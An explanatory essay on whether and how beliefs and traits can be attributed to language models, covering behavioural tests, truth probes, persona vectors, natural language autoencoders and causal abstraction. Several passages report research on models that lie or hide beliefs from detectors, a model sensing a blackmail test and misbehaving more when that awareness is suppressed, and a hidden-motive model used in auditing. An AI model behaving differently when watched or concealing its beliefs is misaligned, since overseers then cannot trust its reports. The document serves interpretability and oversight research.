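Whether the tosses came as a list or a summary made a large difference to the language models. Li and colleagues took lists and summaries of 64 tosses that had led a model to nearly the same estimate, then added the same 16 tosses to both. In four of the six models given this test, the new tosses moved the estimate 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after a summary as after a list. In another model, they moved it 2.5 times as far after a list. Across nine open-weight models, 64 tosses carried as much weight as 20 to 53 tosses when listed and 9 to 151 when summarised. Models with 397 billion parameters came no closer to 64 than models with 8 billion.

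The wording of the question also affected the answers. After reading a source's estimate of the coin's bias, one model never revised that estimate when asked how many heads to expect in 100 tosses, but did revise it when asked about the next toss. An ideal reasoner would answer both questions from the same belief.

Li and colleagues propose that these models estimate the weight of their evidence afresh from whatever text they re-read, rather than keeping a count. Two further experiments fit this. In the first, they steered a model's activations so that it answered as if it had seen many heads, although the text contained no such tosses. In both 8-billion-parameter models, 16 new tosses removed most of the effect, while a passage about a library left it in place. In a larger model with a different architecture, however, the steered answer lasted about as well as an ordinary one. In the second,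 they let three models reason before answering. The models wrote down the counts, added the new tosses and answered from the total, and 64 tosses then had the effect of between 58 and 67 in either form.

That last result may explain why Smolin and Wilder found so much order, since their prompts told the models to reason first. It also limits what an attribution such as "the model thinks heads is 55% likely" can predict. If a model answers without reasoning, an observer who knows only its current estimate can't tell whether the next few observations will overturn it. We still attribute beliefs to people, who have a milder version of this problem because their confidence depends more on how striking the evidence is than on how much of it there is.

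### Beliefs without known desires

Suppose that a model recommends screening a patient for kidney disease. It may think that disease is likely, or it may think that disease is unlikely and that missing it would be terrible. If $p$ is its degree of belief and it regards a missed case as $r$ times as bad as an unnecessary test, it should recommend screening whenever

$$r\times\frac{p}{1-p}>1$$

A belief of 50% with $r=1$ and a belief of 20% with $r=4$ give the same value on the left. An observer can infer the product from the decision, but needs to know one factor to work out the other.

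Smith and colleagues describe belief, desire and action as a triad in which knowing any two lets you guess the third. We usually know what animals want, so if a hungry fox digs under a tree, we can infer that it probably expects to find food there. Nobody has a similar list of drives for language models, so an observer has to infer both beliefs and desires from actions alone. If a model only converses, it is also unclear what counts as an action. A person who says a safe is empty and then breaks into it shows that they believe there is something inside. But when a chatbot contradicts itself, it only produces two sentences, and neither is obviously an action that shows whether it believes the other.

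The natural remedy is to specify the desires in the prompt, as Smolin and Wilder did with their costs and bets, but this works only if the model adopts them. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* cites a finding by Yamin and colleagues that models tend to revert to their own preferences. Suppose a prompt sets $r$ at 2, but the model still weighs missed cases as if $r$ were 10. It will recommend screening at a belief of 10%, because $10\times\frac{0.1}{0.9}$ is greater than 1. An observer who trusts the prompt will conclude that the model's belief is at least 33%.

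Observing more choices can expose some of these errors, but several interpretations may still fit. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, applies an old argument of W. V. O. Quine and Donald Davidson to AI agents, that several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires may make equally good sense of everything an agent does. It uses this argument against David Chalmers's proposal for "thought logging", a running record of a system's beliefs, desires and intentions derived from its internal processes. If several sets fit equally well, there is no unique record to derive. The abstract concludes that we must either reject interpretationism or defend strict constraints that single out one interpretation. Dennett would have chosen neither, since he accepted that the facts about belief can be indeterminate.

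The successful tests already rely on constraints. Smolin and Wilder's model fixes the scale of $z$ by assuming that, on average, the probability a language model reports equals its degree of belief. That assumption is reasonable and makes the other results easy to understand, but it is a choice about how to interpret the language model. Someone else could stretch the scale, adjust the attributed preferences to match, and predict the same decisions.

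Two interpretations can predict the same choices but disagree about what the model believed. Either is good enough for predicting who gets screened, but the disagreement matters if we want to decide whether the model lied when it told a patient that the risk was 20%, because that depends on what it believed. Anyone who thinks there is a fact about what the model believed will want evidence from inside the model.

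### A machine that looks up its answers

In 1981, Ned Block gave a more general reason to look inside a system, using a thought experiment that Grzankowski (2024) retells in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*. In a conversation of limited length, there are finitely many sensible things to say at each turn, so programmers could in principle store every sensible conversation in a computer. Whenever someone typed a message, the computer would find the conversation so far in its table and print the next line. It would talk as well as any person, but Block thought it obvious that it would have no intelligence.

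With only 1,000 sensible remarks at each turn, the table would need $10^{60}$ entries to cover conversations of 20 remarks, more than there are atoms in the Earth. No actual language model can work this way, but the objection is about what belief is. The hypothesis that the machine has beliefs fits its replies as well as the same hypothesis fits a person's, and it is far simpler than the table. Interpretationists must either accept that the machine has beliefs or add a requirement about how a system produces its behaviour.

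Grzankowski favours such a requirement. He criticises a 2023 study in which Microsoft researchers gave GPT-4 tasks modelled on psychological tests and reported "sparks" of general intelligence. He argues that we trust similar tests on children and crows partly because we know their brains resemble those of adults, who clearly think, and that we have no such knowledge about GPT-4. He wants evidence that a system processes its internal symbols because of what they mean, and borrows an account of this from the philosopher Fred Dretske. For example, a creature might have an internal state that reliably occurs when fruit is overhead, and learn to reach when that state occurs because reaching then brings food. On Dretske's account, the state has come to represent fruit, and its meaning helps to explain the reaching. Grzankowski thinks that training could give a network such states, and that only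 research on its internals could show that it had them.

One of Grzankowski's own examples counts against his argument. Clever Hans was a horse who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof, but he was responding to people's unintended cues and succeeded only when the questioner knew the answer. Investigators discovered this by varying who asked the questions and what Hans could see, which Grzankowski grants was just more observation of behaviour.

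In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that internal methods depend on observation of this kind. Researchers typically look for a state that meets a list of conditions for belief, such as being accurate, fitting with other beliefs and guiding behaviour. Friedman and Duede object that other states could meet the same conditions. Their main example is acceptance, which means treating something as settled for the purpose of acting, whether or not one believes it. A walker who thinks a frozen pond would probably hold their weight may still accept that it won't and walk around it. Acceptance guides action and is fairly coherent, so researchers using a probe could easily mistake it for belief. But acceptance changes with the practical stakes, while belief responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts.

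Evidence about plans can be just as ambiguous. When a model writes a rhyming couplet, a rhyme it doesn't use can still influence the line. Friedman and Duede discuss an argument that this shows the model is not committed enough to have a human-like intention. They reply that people who have settled on a plan often keep a fallback in mind and let it shape what they do. To find out whether the unused rhyme is a fallback, researchers would have to see what the model does when its chosen rhyme becomes unavailable.

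Some researchers propose studying models as participants in conversations, and varying the prompts, available tools, earlier text and training. They compare this with research on the brain, where neuroscientists have pointed out that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. In their view, this approach can answer many questions about when to trust a model without deciding whether it has beliefs. They acknowledge the difficulty posed by models that recognize tests and change their behaviour, but may still be too optimistic about such models.

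Their argument doesn't answer Block's, because no amount of conversation would distinguish his machine from a person. But it does show that researchers need behavioural tests before they search inside a real model. In the bleach case, they could first change only the stakes, from a quiz question to a parent cleaning a nursery, and then change only the evidence, by adding a credible report that the mixture is harmless. If Claude treats the mixture as toxic in both settings but changes its answer after the report, they know to look for a state in its activations that changes with the report but not with the stakes.

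## Finding internal states that match beliefs and traits

Suppose researchers look inside Claude for a state that changes with the report but not with the stakes, and find a feature that is active whenever the conversation is about toxic gas. The feature isn't yet a belief that the mixture is toxic, because it might also be active if Claude thought the mixture was harmless or was only imagining that it was toxic.

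Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, separates finding a model's concepts from finding its propositional attitudes. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as "the mixture is toxic". An attitude is a stance towards it, such as believing it, wanting it to be true or supposing it for the sake of argument. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the proposition isn't enough either, since a model that believes lenders often refuse loans to some group is very different from one that has this as a goal.

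### A log of beliefs and goals

Chalmers proposes a thought log, kept by a second program that would work out a system's attitudes from its architecture, weights and activations and, where relevant, its surroundings. His sample log for a chess program has four entries: the goal of winning, a judgment with probability 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. A log for the bleach request might contain the judgment that the mixture gives off a toxic gas, the goal of not helping anyone get hurt, and the refusal. Chalmers would also like logs to show which attitudes led to which. Without those links, we couldn't tell from the log whether Claude refused because of the toxicity.

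No log of a model's attitudes could be complete. Anyone who believes that the mixture is toxic arguably also believes that either it is toxic or the moon is made of cheese, and the list of such alternatives is endless. Chalmers suggests logging only the attitudes that are active at a given moment, which a network would hold in its activations. The log would then omit what Claude knows about chloramine while it discusses gardening, because that knowledge would be in the weights. Some attitudes might also depend on whether a computation ever finishes, which no program can determine in every case.

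A more serious obstacle is that nobody has a complete theory of what gives an internal state its content. Some theories base content on the information a state carries, so a neuron represents edges because it fires when there are edges. Others base it on what the state makes the system do. Theories based on information work well for perception but less well for concepts like addition or democracy. Theories based on use work better for those concepts but often leave several interpretations open. Many philosophers now combine the two approaches, and the methods in this section can be judged by how much evidence they provide about what information a state carries and how the system uses it.

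One objection to the project is that propositions are the wrong unit for describing a network. Belief and desire may be crude categories even for people, as Churchland argued, and language models differ greatly from people. Chalmers replies that the log can use broader categories, including map-like representations that no sentence captures. In this broad sense, even a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of reaching 70. This lets the project continue, but an entry in the log then wouldn't show that a system has beliefs in the sense people do.

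Whether a network combines concepts into anything like a proposition is partly an empirical question. Chalmers describes work by Feng and colleagues, who trained one probe to find names in a model's activations and another to find countries. A third probe matched each name to its country, using a part of the activation space where the two had similar values. Together the probes could recover "Greg lives in Italy" rather than just "Greg" and "Italy". This worked for a small, artificial set of facts, which is far from an open-ended log.

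### Four conditions for a belief

A standard way to elicit honest beliefs from people is to pay them for accuracy. Someone who reports a probability $x$ might receive $1-(1-x)^2$ dollars if the event happens and $1-x^2$ if it doesn't. A person who thinks the probability is 0.8 expects 84 cents from saying so and only 80 cents from claiming to be certain. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that nobody can pay a language model, and that it might not care about money anyway. They propose instead looking inside the model for a state that marks sentences as true or false and that the model uses when generating text.

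The usual candidate for a belief is the direction that a truth probe finds, which separates the model's activations at the end of true statements from those at the end of false ones. Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions for treating such a state as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree, and the better a state meets them, the more useful it is to describe it as a belief.

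Accuracy means that the state should mostly match the facts on subjects the model has had a chance to learn about. Truth probes do well here, though Jansma (2026), in *Truth is not a direction*, adapts a proof by Alfred Tarski to argue that no probe can be right about everything. For example, any rating the probe gives the sentence "The probe rates this sentence false" is wrong, because rating it true makes it false and rating it false makes it true. People can't correctly judge every such sentence about themselves either, yet they still have beliefs, so the argument counts more against calling a direction "truth" than against calling it a belief.

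Coherence requires a probe's ratings to fit together. A probe that gives "the mixture is toxic" a probability of 0.9 should give its denial about 0.1. In earlier work, Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes which were accurate on plain statements often failed when the same statements contained "not". Attempts to edit a model's beliefs can fail in a similar way. Chalmers discusses an experiment in which researchers altered one layer of a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, but it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower".

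The uniformity condition requires the same way of reading a state to work across subjects and situations. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, provide evidence that truth and lie probes don't meet it. They tested lie detectors on 31 open-weight models whose prompts gave them instructions or motives to lie, and all the detectors worked better on more capable models. They also trained 13 models to hold beliefs and hide them, and checked those beliefs against the models' written reasoning. The activation probes did much worse on these 13. A judge that read the written reasoning still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (guessing would score 0.5), but this was partly because the researchers had selected beliefs that showed up in the reasoning. They conclude that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

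An internal state that correlates with a fact becomes something like a belief when the network uses it. Chalmers's best example is a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on the board game Othello. A probe could detect from the activations whether the square e4 held a black or a white tile. When the researchers changed the activations from "black" to "white", the network made moves that suited a white tile on e4, so it was evidently using that state to choose its moves.

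### A scholar of 1500

In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) tested the use condition for truth probes. He prompted models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500, and gave them falsehoods that people believed at the time. With this persona, the models rated 41% to 89% of the falsehoods true, compared with 3% to 6% at baseline, and the probe's readings also moved towards "true".

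If the truth directions were producing these answers, removing them should have brought the answers back towards normal. But removing them reduced the persona's effect by only 0% to 13%. For example, if the persona had raised the share of falsehoods that a model called true from 5% to 65%, a 13% reduction would lower that share only to about 57%.

Ghosh then tried a probe at the position where the model produces its answer. Its readings correlated much more strongly with the answers (0.82 to 0.94), but it accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. An internal state can therefore track a model's answers closely while having little influence on them. The results were similar when the models wrote whole sentences.

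The use condition clearly fails. Whether the accuracy condition also fails depends on whose belief the probe is meant to find. A scholar in 1500 would think that the Sun goes round the Earth, so a reading of "true" for that claim could be correct about the character's belief and wrong about the Assistant's. A team that wanted to know what the network takes to be true, whichever character it is writing, couldn't rely on this probe.

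Ghosh is fairly confident of the effect but less sure of the mechanism. He tested only linear probes, which look for a single direction. A network might keep the same information in several places, or in a form that no single direction captures. Removing one direction would then leave another copy to determine the answer. So the experiment shows that the truth directions don't work as beliefs in these models, but the models could still have some other state that does.

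The evidence so far is better that preferences meet the same condition. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* reports a direction that predicts which of two tasks a model will choose and tracks the model's preferences as prompts change them. In Gemma-3-27B, steering along this direction changed the model's choices. A probe trained on the helpful assistant also predicted and steered the choices of very different personas, which is some evidence of uniformity.

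### Directions for character traits

To match a trait with an internal state, researchers need a state that accompanies the behaviour, because a trait isn't an attitude to a proposition. Someone can flatter without thinking about flattery, and Chalmers notes that a "sycophancy" feature may correspond to how a model behaves rather than to a concept it is using.

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues described an automated way to find one. They start from a description of a trait in ordinary words, and a language model turns it into pairs of opposite instructions, such as to be evil or to be kind, along with questions that might bring the trait out. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of instruction. The persona vector is then the difference between its average activations in the two sets of answers:

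$$v=\bar h_{\text{trait}}-\bar h_{\text{opposite}}$$

A model can be steered by adding a multiple of a trait's vector $v$ to its activations $h$ while it writes, giving $h+\alpha v$. A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the trait and a negative one suppresses it. Adding the vector for evil made the models write malicious answers, and adding the one for sycophancy made them flatter and agree with the user. Strong steering also made the models less capable. Without steering, the vectors can be used to partly predict how strongly a reply will show a trait from the activations just before it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes later work that found ten vectors, one for each end of each Big Five personality dimension, and combined them by simple arithmetic.

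In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues looked for an internal state that matches the Assistant character. They had three open-weight models, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, play 275 roles and averaged the activations for each role. The largest difference among the roles ran from characters much like the Assistant, such as consultants, to fantastical ones, such as ghosts. They defined the Assistant axis as the model's average activations in its ordinary role minus the average across the other roles.

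When Lu and colleagues steered the models away from the Assistant, the models took on other identities more readily and sometimes invented a human past. With strong steering, their writing often became mystical or theatrical. Steering towards the Assistant made the models resist prompts that used role play to get harmful answers. Lu and colleagues also tried a gentler intervention that changed the activations only when they drifted outside the Assistant's normal range. It roughly halved the harmful answers to such prompts with little loss of ability.

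These directions meet the use condition more clearly than the truth probes do, but their labels are less certain. A difference in averages includes everything that distinguishes the two sets of answers, and evil answers may also be more melodramatic than kind ones. Since the researchers built the vector from answers that displayed the trait, it's not very surprising that adding it produces more such answers. Better evidence comes from situations that weren't used to build it. If activity along the evil vector also rises when a model quietly sabotages code, without any melodrama, the label is probably right.

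### Putting activations into words

Probes and persona vectors only find what researchers have already thought to look for. Natural language autoencoders don't have this limitation, and of all the methods here, their output looks most like Chalmers's log. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls the copy of the model that describes an activation the verbalizer, and the copy that rebuilds the activation from the description the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score the reconstructions $\hat h$ of the original activations $h$ by the fraction of variance explained, where $\bar h$ is the average activation:

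$$1-\frac{\text{average of }\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\text{average of }\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A good reconstruction score shows that the verbalizer's words carry information about the activation, but not that they are true. Because the verbalizer and reconstructor learn together, they could in principle use a private code. If the verbalizer swapped "rabbit" and "mouse" and the reconstructor learned the same swap, every reconstruction would be as good as before, but the descriptions using those words would be wrong.

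Fraser-Taliente and colleagues keep the descriptions close to English by first training the verbalizer to reproduce summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of the text that led up to each activation. This alone gives a score of about 0.3 to 0.4, and a penalty then discourages the modules from moving too far from ordinary language. The descriptions still contain invented details. One quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was nowhere in the text. The mistakes usually fit the theme. For example, the description of a passage about a dynasty might name a king from that dynasty whom the passage never mentions, which may still help the reconstructor.

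Researchers therefore need other ways to check whether the descriptions are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the couplet about the rabbit, this time with Claude Opus 4.6. The description of the model's activations at the end of the first line mentioned a coming rhyme on "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse and "habit" to "house" throughout the description, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations made the model end the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In another case, an early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that it had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. That led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies.

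Claims about what the model believes are harder to check. In a test that gave Claude an opportunity for blackmail, one description read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", though Claude had written nothing like it. Anthropic found signs of such suspicion on 26% of problems in a well-known coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations from users who had agreed to share them. Making test prompts more realistic lowered the rate. The descriptions clearly depend on something about tests. But the verbalizer first learned to summarize text, so its output might only reflect that the prompt looks like a test, whether or not Claude takes it to be one. The steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 is better evidence that such a state affects what a model does, because misbehaviour rose after researchers suppressed a similar awareness.

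The descriptions can be useful even when some of them are wrong. Anthropic gave auditors a model with a hidden motive. It had trained the model to put chocolate in recipes and ask for tips, among other odd habits. Without access to the training data, auditors identified the motive 12% to 15% of the time when they had the autoencoders, and less than 3% of the time when they had only other tools.

### Neurons or learned features

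All these methods read the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. Researchers disagree about which parts of a network the methods should read. The most famous neuron that responds to seemingly unrelated things, in an old image model called InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The standard explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons represents unrelated things with the same ones. If that is right, researchers have to train a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate these things, and the parts they match with beliefs are parts of that model's representation of the original network.

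Cammarata thinks the trouble with InceptionV1 was its design. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. For the language model Qwen3-32B, he counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately and estimates that about 90% have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. He explains that many neurons that seem to mix different jobs began with one and expanded from it. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters.

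Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely using neurons as using the features of sparse autoencoders. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. A judge that had only the description could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, though this was fairly easy because the alternative was random text. A harder test replaced a neuron's activity with token-by-token predictions of it, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.

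Some of the disagreement depends on whether one looks at what activates a neuron or at how the neuron affects the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a Llama model that is active for two otherwise unrelated inputs, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the sampled cases. They also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

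The main challenge is the number of neurons involved. The pruning test by Tigges and colleagues, which raised the loss by 2.9%, covered only one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same rise in 23 models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons, with the share falling from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family. But the number needed for each token rises with size, and the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. Even if each neuron is easy to understand, the set behind one answer might be too large for anyone to take in.

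Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects networks to pack extra features into the residual stream, where space is short, but not into the neurons, where the overlap would cause too much interference. If she is right, researchers still need to untangle the directions that truth probes and persona vectors use, despite Cammarata's evidence about neurons.

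For the belief that the mixture is toxic, a direction in the residual stream would give a short bridge law, while neurons might give a long list of parts related to chlorine, poison and cleaning. Neither has yet proved better in practical comparisons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but steer models about as well as trained methods do. Neurons are better evidence in one respect, because researchers choose which ones to look at but don't build them to fit the label. A probe's direction comes from the researchers' own examples of true and false sentences, so its match with the label is partly a result of how they trained it.

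## Checking that the match is causal and not trivial

Probes can pick up information that a model never uses. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) constructed a small network in which this happens by design. Steering shows that a direction affects the output, but not that it plays the role its label describes. The stricter test is to change the state and check whether the output changes in the way the interpretation predicts.

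### Swapping one state for another

A simple algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the algorithm and on the matching parts of the network have matching effects. Researchers usually state the algorithm in terms that people understand. For example, "Work out whether the request is dangerous, and refuse if it is" is an interpretive claim that is precise enough to test this way.

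Geiger and colleagues explain the method with a network that adds three digits. The proposed algorithm adds $a$ and $b$, then adds $c$. On the input (1, 2, 3), both the algorithm and the network give 6. Researchers choose a location where they think the network stores $a+b$, run the network on (4, 5, 6) and copy the activations at that location. They then run it on (1, 2, 3) again, paste in the copied activations and let the rest of the computation continue. This is an interchange intervention. The same swap in the algorithm replaces 1 + 2 with 4 + 5 and leaves $c$ alone:

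$$(4+5)+3=12$$

If the hypothesis is right, the network should now output 12. An output of 6 would suggest that the location plays no part in the sum, and 15 would suggest that it already holds the total of all three numbers.

Even a result of 12 doesn't show that the network has added $a$ and $b$ by this point. A location that stored 4 and 5 separately for later layers to add would give the same result. Researchers can test for this by trying to swap $a$ alone. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) compares such competing hypotheses at each layer of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, including hypotheses that the model has so far summed none, two or all three of the numbers.

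One swap could succeed by luck, so researchers make many and report the interchange intervention accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{\text{swaps after which network and algorithm give the same output}}{\text{all swaps tried}}$$

If they agree after 930 of 1,000 swaps, the accuracy is 0.93. This should be compared with the accuracy for a location that has no effect. With digits from 0 to 9, that baseline is about 0.067, because two random inputs have the same $a+b$ that often. On a yes-or-no task, it might be 0.5.

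Geiger and colleagues also tried the method on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They trained it to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An algorithm that combines phrases step by step supplied the correct answers. BERT got 88% of the hardest test right, and swaps showed that it partly reproduced the algorithm's structure. An older type of network got 46% right and showed no such structure.

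In the bleach case, researchers could copy the supposed danger state into a request for a soap advertisement, which should make Claude refuse. Copying the state from the soap request into the bleach request should make Claude write the bleach advertisement. If Claude refused the soap advertisement with a warning about chloramine, the state would have to contain more information than "this is dangerous".

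An explanation is faithful if it describes the process that actually produced the output, rather than one that might have. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) treats causal abstraction as sufficient for faithfulness, and says that an algorithm with perfect accuracy "is an explanation of how the network behaves". Whether that is right depends on how freely researchers can choose which parts of the network match which parts of the algorithm.

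### When every algorithm matches

Networks rarely keep a variable in a distinct group of neurons, so researchers rewrite the activations in new coordinates, swap some of those coordinates and convert the result back. The function that rewrites them, $\phi$, is called the alignment map and must be reversible. In the standard method, distributed alignment search, $\phi$ is a rotation that researchers train so that swaps give the algorithm's outputs as often as possible, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a rotation.

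Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if $\phi$ can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that performs the task. They make five assumptions:

- It is possible to number the inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as it is for all finite texts.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
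- At every layer, each possible output has some activations that would lead to it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Most large networks probably come close to meeting these assumptions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that the second almost surely holds for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding.

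The proof works by building the algorithm into the map. Suppose a network adds $b$ and $c$ first, but someone wants to show that it adds $a$ and $b$ first. We can number the inputs, so we can also number the activations they produce. The map can then rewrite each activation so that every new coordinate identifies the whole input on its own. We call one of these coordinates "$a+b$". The definition allows this because once we know the input was (4, 5, 6), we can work out that $a+b$ is 9.

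After a swap, the "$a+b$" coordinate identifies (4, 5, 6) and the others identify (1, 2, 3). No ordinary input produces this combination, so we can still choose which activation the map converts it back into. By the third assumption, there are activations from which the later layers output 12, and we choose one that isn't already in use. There are always enough unused activations to do the same for every other combination. Every swap then gives the output the algorithm predicts, although the network never computes $a+b$. For an algorithm with several steps, the proof repeats this construction layer by layer.

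The construction needs numbers of unlimited precision, which real computers don't have, so Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested whether such maps can be found in practice. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. In a typical example, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to somebody, and the model should complete the sentence with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. With a flexible enough map, they got 100% accuracy on models with random weights, which can't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover these models, because they violate the fifth assumption.

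They also trained a small network to determine whether two pairs of items both matched or both differed. With rotations, the accuracy of the natural algorithm fell in the third layer, which seems to show where the network stores its two comparisons, but the fall disappeared with flexible maps. Flexible maps also reached over 80% accuracy on an untrained network. However, an algorithm that begins by copying the first item stayed near 50% with every kind of map, so training can fail to find a suitable map even when one exists.

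### Rocks and walls

Philosophers had met this problem before. Putnam had remarked that everything fits some table of states, and in *Representation and Reality* (1988) he developed this into an argument that ordinary objects implement every finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states. A rock's physical state changes slightly from one second to the next. If the automaton goes through states A, B, A and B, we can label the rock's states in the first and third seconds "A" and those in the second and fourth "B", and under these labels the rock has implemented the automaton. John Searle argued similarly in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) that the wall behind him was running a word processor.

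The usual reply is that these labels cover only what the rock actually did, not what it would have done with a different input. A computer running the program would have done something else with that input. Chalmers added that a program's state has parts, so each part should correspond to some part of the object, and the object's parts should have the same causal relations as the program's.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, point out that the new theorem is stronger than Putnam's and Searle's arguments. Every algorithm still matches the network, even though interchange interventions test counterfactuals and each variable has its own coordinate. They accept that the network implements all these algorithms, because even a contrived map would let someone control it in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every true claim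 of this kind explains much. People usually want to know what a system will do with new inputs or after more training, as well as understand the cases they have already seen.

If they are right, "Claude checks for danger and then refuses" could be true in their minimal sense, and we could still learn almost nothing about Claude from it. The claim has to meet some further condition to be worth making.

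### Limiting the map

The easiest condition to apply is that the map must be linear, as a rotation is. The next layer starts by multiplying the activations by weights, so it can easily use whatever a linear map finds. The Pythia results also support this condition. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps became accurate at about the same time as the model learned the task, while the most flexible maps were accurate from the start. Sutter, Minder and colleagues find this pattern suggestive but say they can't justify the inference formally.

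Restricting the map also requires an assumption about how networks store information. Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss small networks, trained to repeat sequences, that recorded a symbol's position in the size of a vector and its identity in the vector's direction. A search limited to linear maps would miss variables that these networks use. Geiger and colleagues know of no such case in a pretrained large language model, which is reassuring but doesn't rule one out.

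Linear maps can also produce false matches. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding one neuron to an ordinary language model. The neuron records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman, but the rest of the model doesn't use its value. The model also has a direction that controls whether it writes "is" or "are". Suppose the neuron's value is −3 for a man and 3 for a woman, and the value along the direction is −1 for the singular and 1 for the plural. "The man next to the counter" has coordinates (−3, −1), and the same phrase with "woman" has (3, −1).

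Now suppose a researcher swaps only the component along the diagonal between the two, $u=(1,1)/\sqrt2$. Replacing the man's component with the woman's gives

$$(-3,-1)+\frac{6}{\sqrt2}\,u=(-3,-1)+(3,3)=(0,2)$$

The second coordinate has gone from −1 to 2, so the model writes "are". The swap has only used an unread neuron to push an unrelated direction, but it makes the model appear to use plural verbs for women. The mistake can be caught here because the unaltered model still writes "is" after "the woman". A false account that fitted the model's ordinary behaviour would be harder to catch. Sutter, Yao and colleagues used linear maps to find such features in real models, in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that passing the swap test is necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to be faithful.

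The match should also hold for new inputs. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained a map on some names and tested it on others, its accuracy was low, as we would expect if the map had memorized answers. Geiger, Harding and Icard favour this condition because we use explanations to predict new cases. For example, if a child compares pairs of shapes and pairs of faces by checking whether the two are the same, the child should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. They cite work in which finding a model's variables with linear maps helped predict how the model would handle variants of a task, such as prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

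The choice of which inputs count as new is still arbitrary. The flexible maps that failed on new names had done well on new sentences with familiar names, even in random networks. A researcher who held out only sentences would therefore report a match that holding out names would have ruled out. For the bleach request, we would have to decide whether the danger state should also respond to other toxic gases, to electrical hazards or to a request for a cruel joke. That depends on what we mean by "dangerous", which we can't determine by examining the network.

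A third option is to allow any map but count its complexity against it. A map that takes more bits to write down than a list of the right answers doesn't capture a pattern in Dennett's sense. But the number of bits depends on the language used to write the map, and nobody has a principled rule for how much extra accuracy should justify an extra layer. Researchers who used probes had the same argument years earlier and never settled it. Comparing a trained model with its random version avoids part of this difficulty. Late in the larger Pythia model's training, maps with one or two layers matched the algorithm perfectly, whereas the random version needed a much more complex map. That difference is evidence that training added something to the model, however complexity should be weighed.

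### The dead salmon

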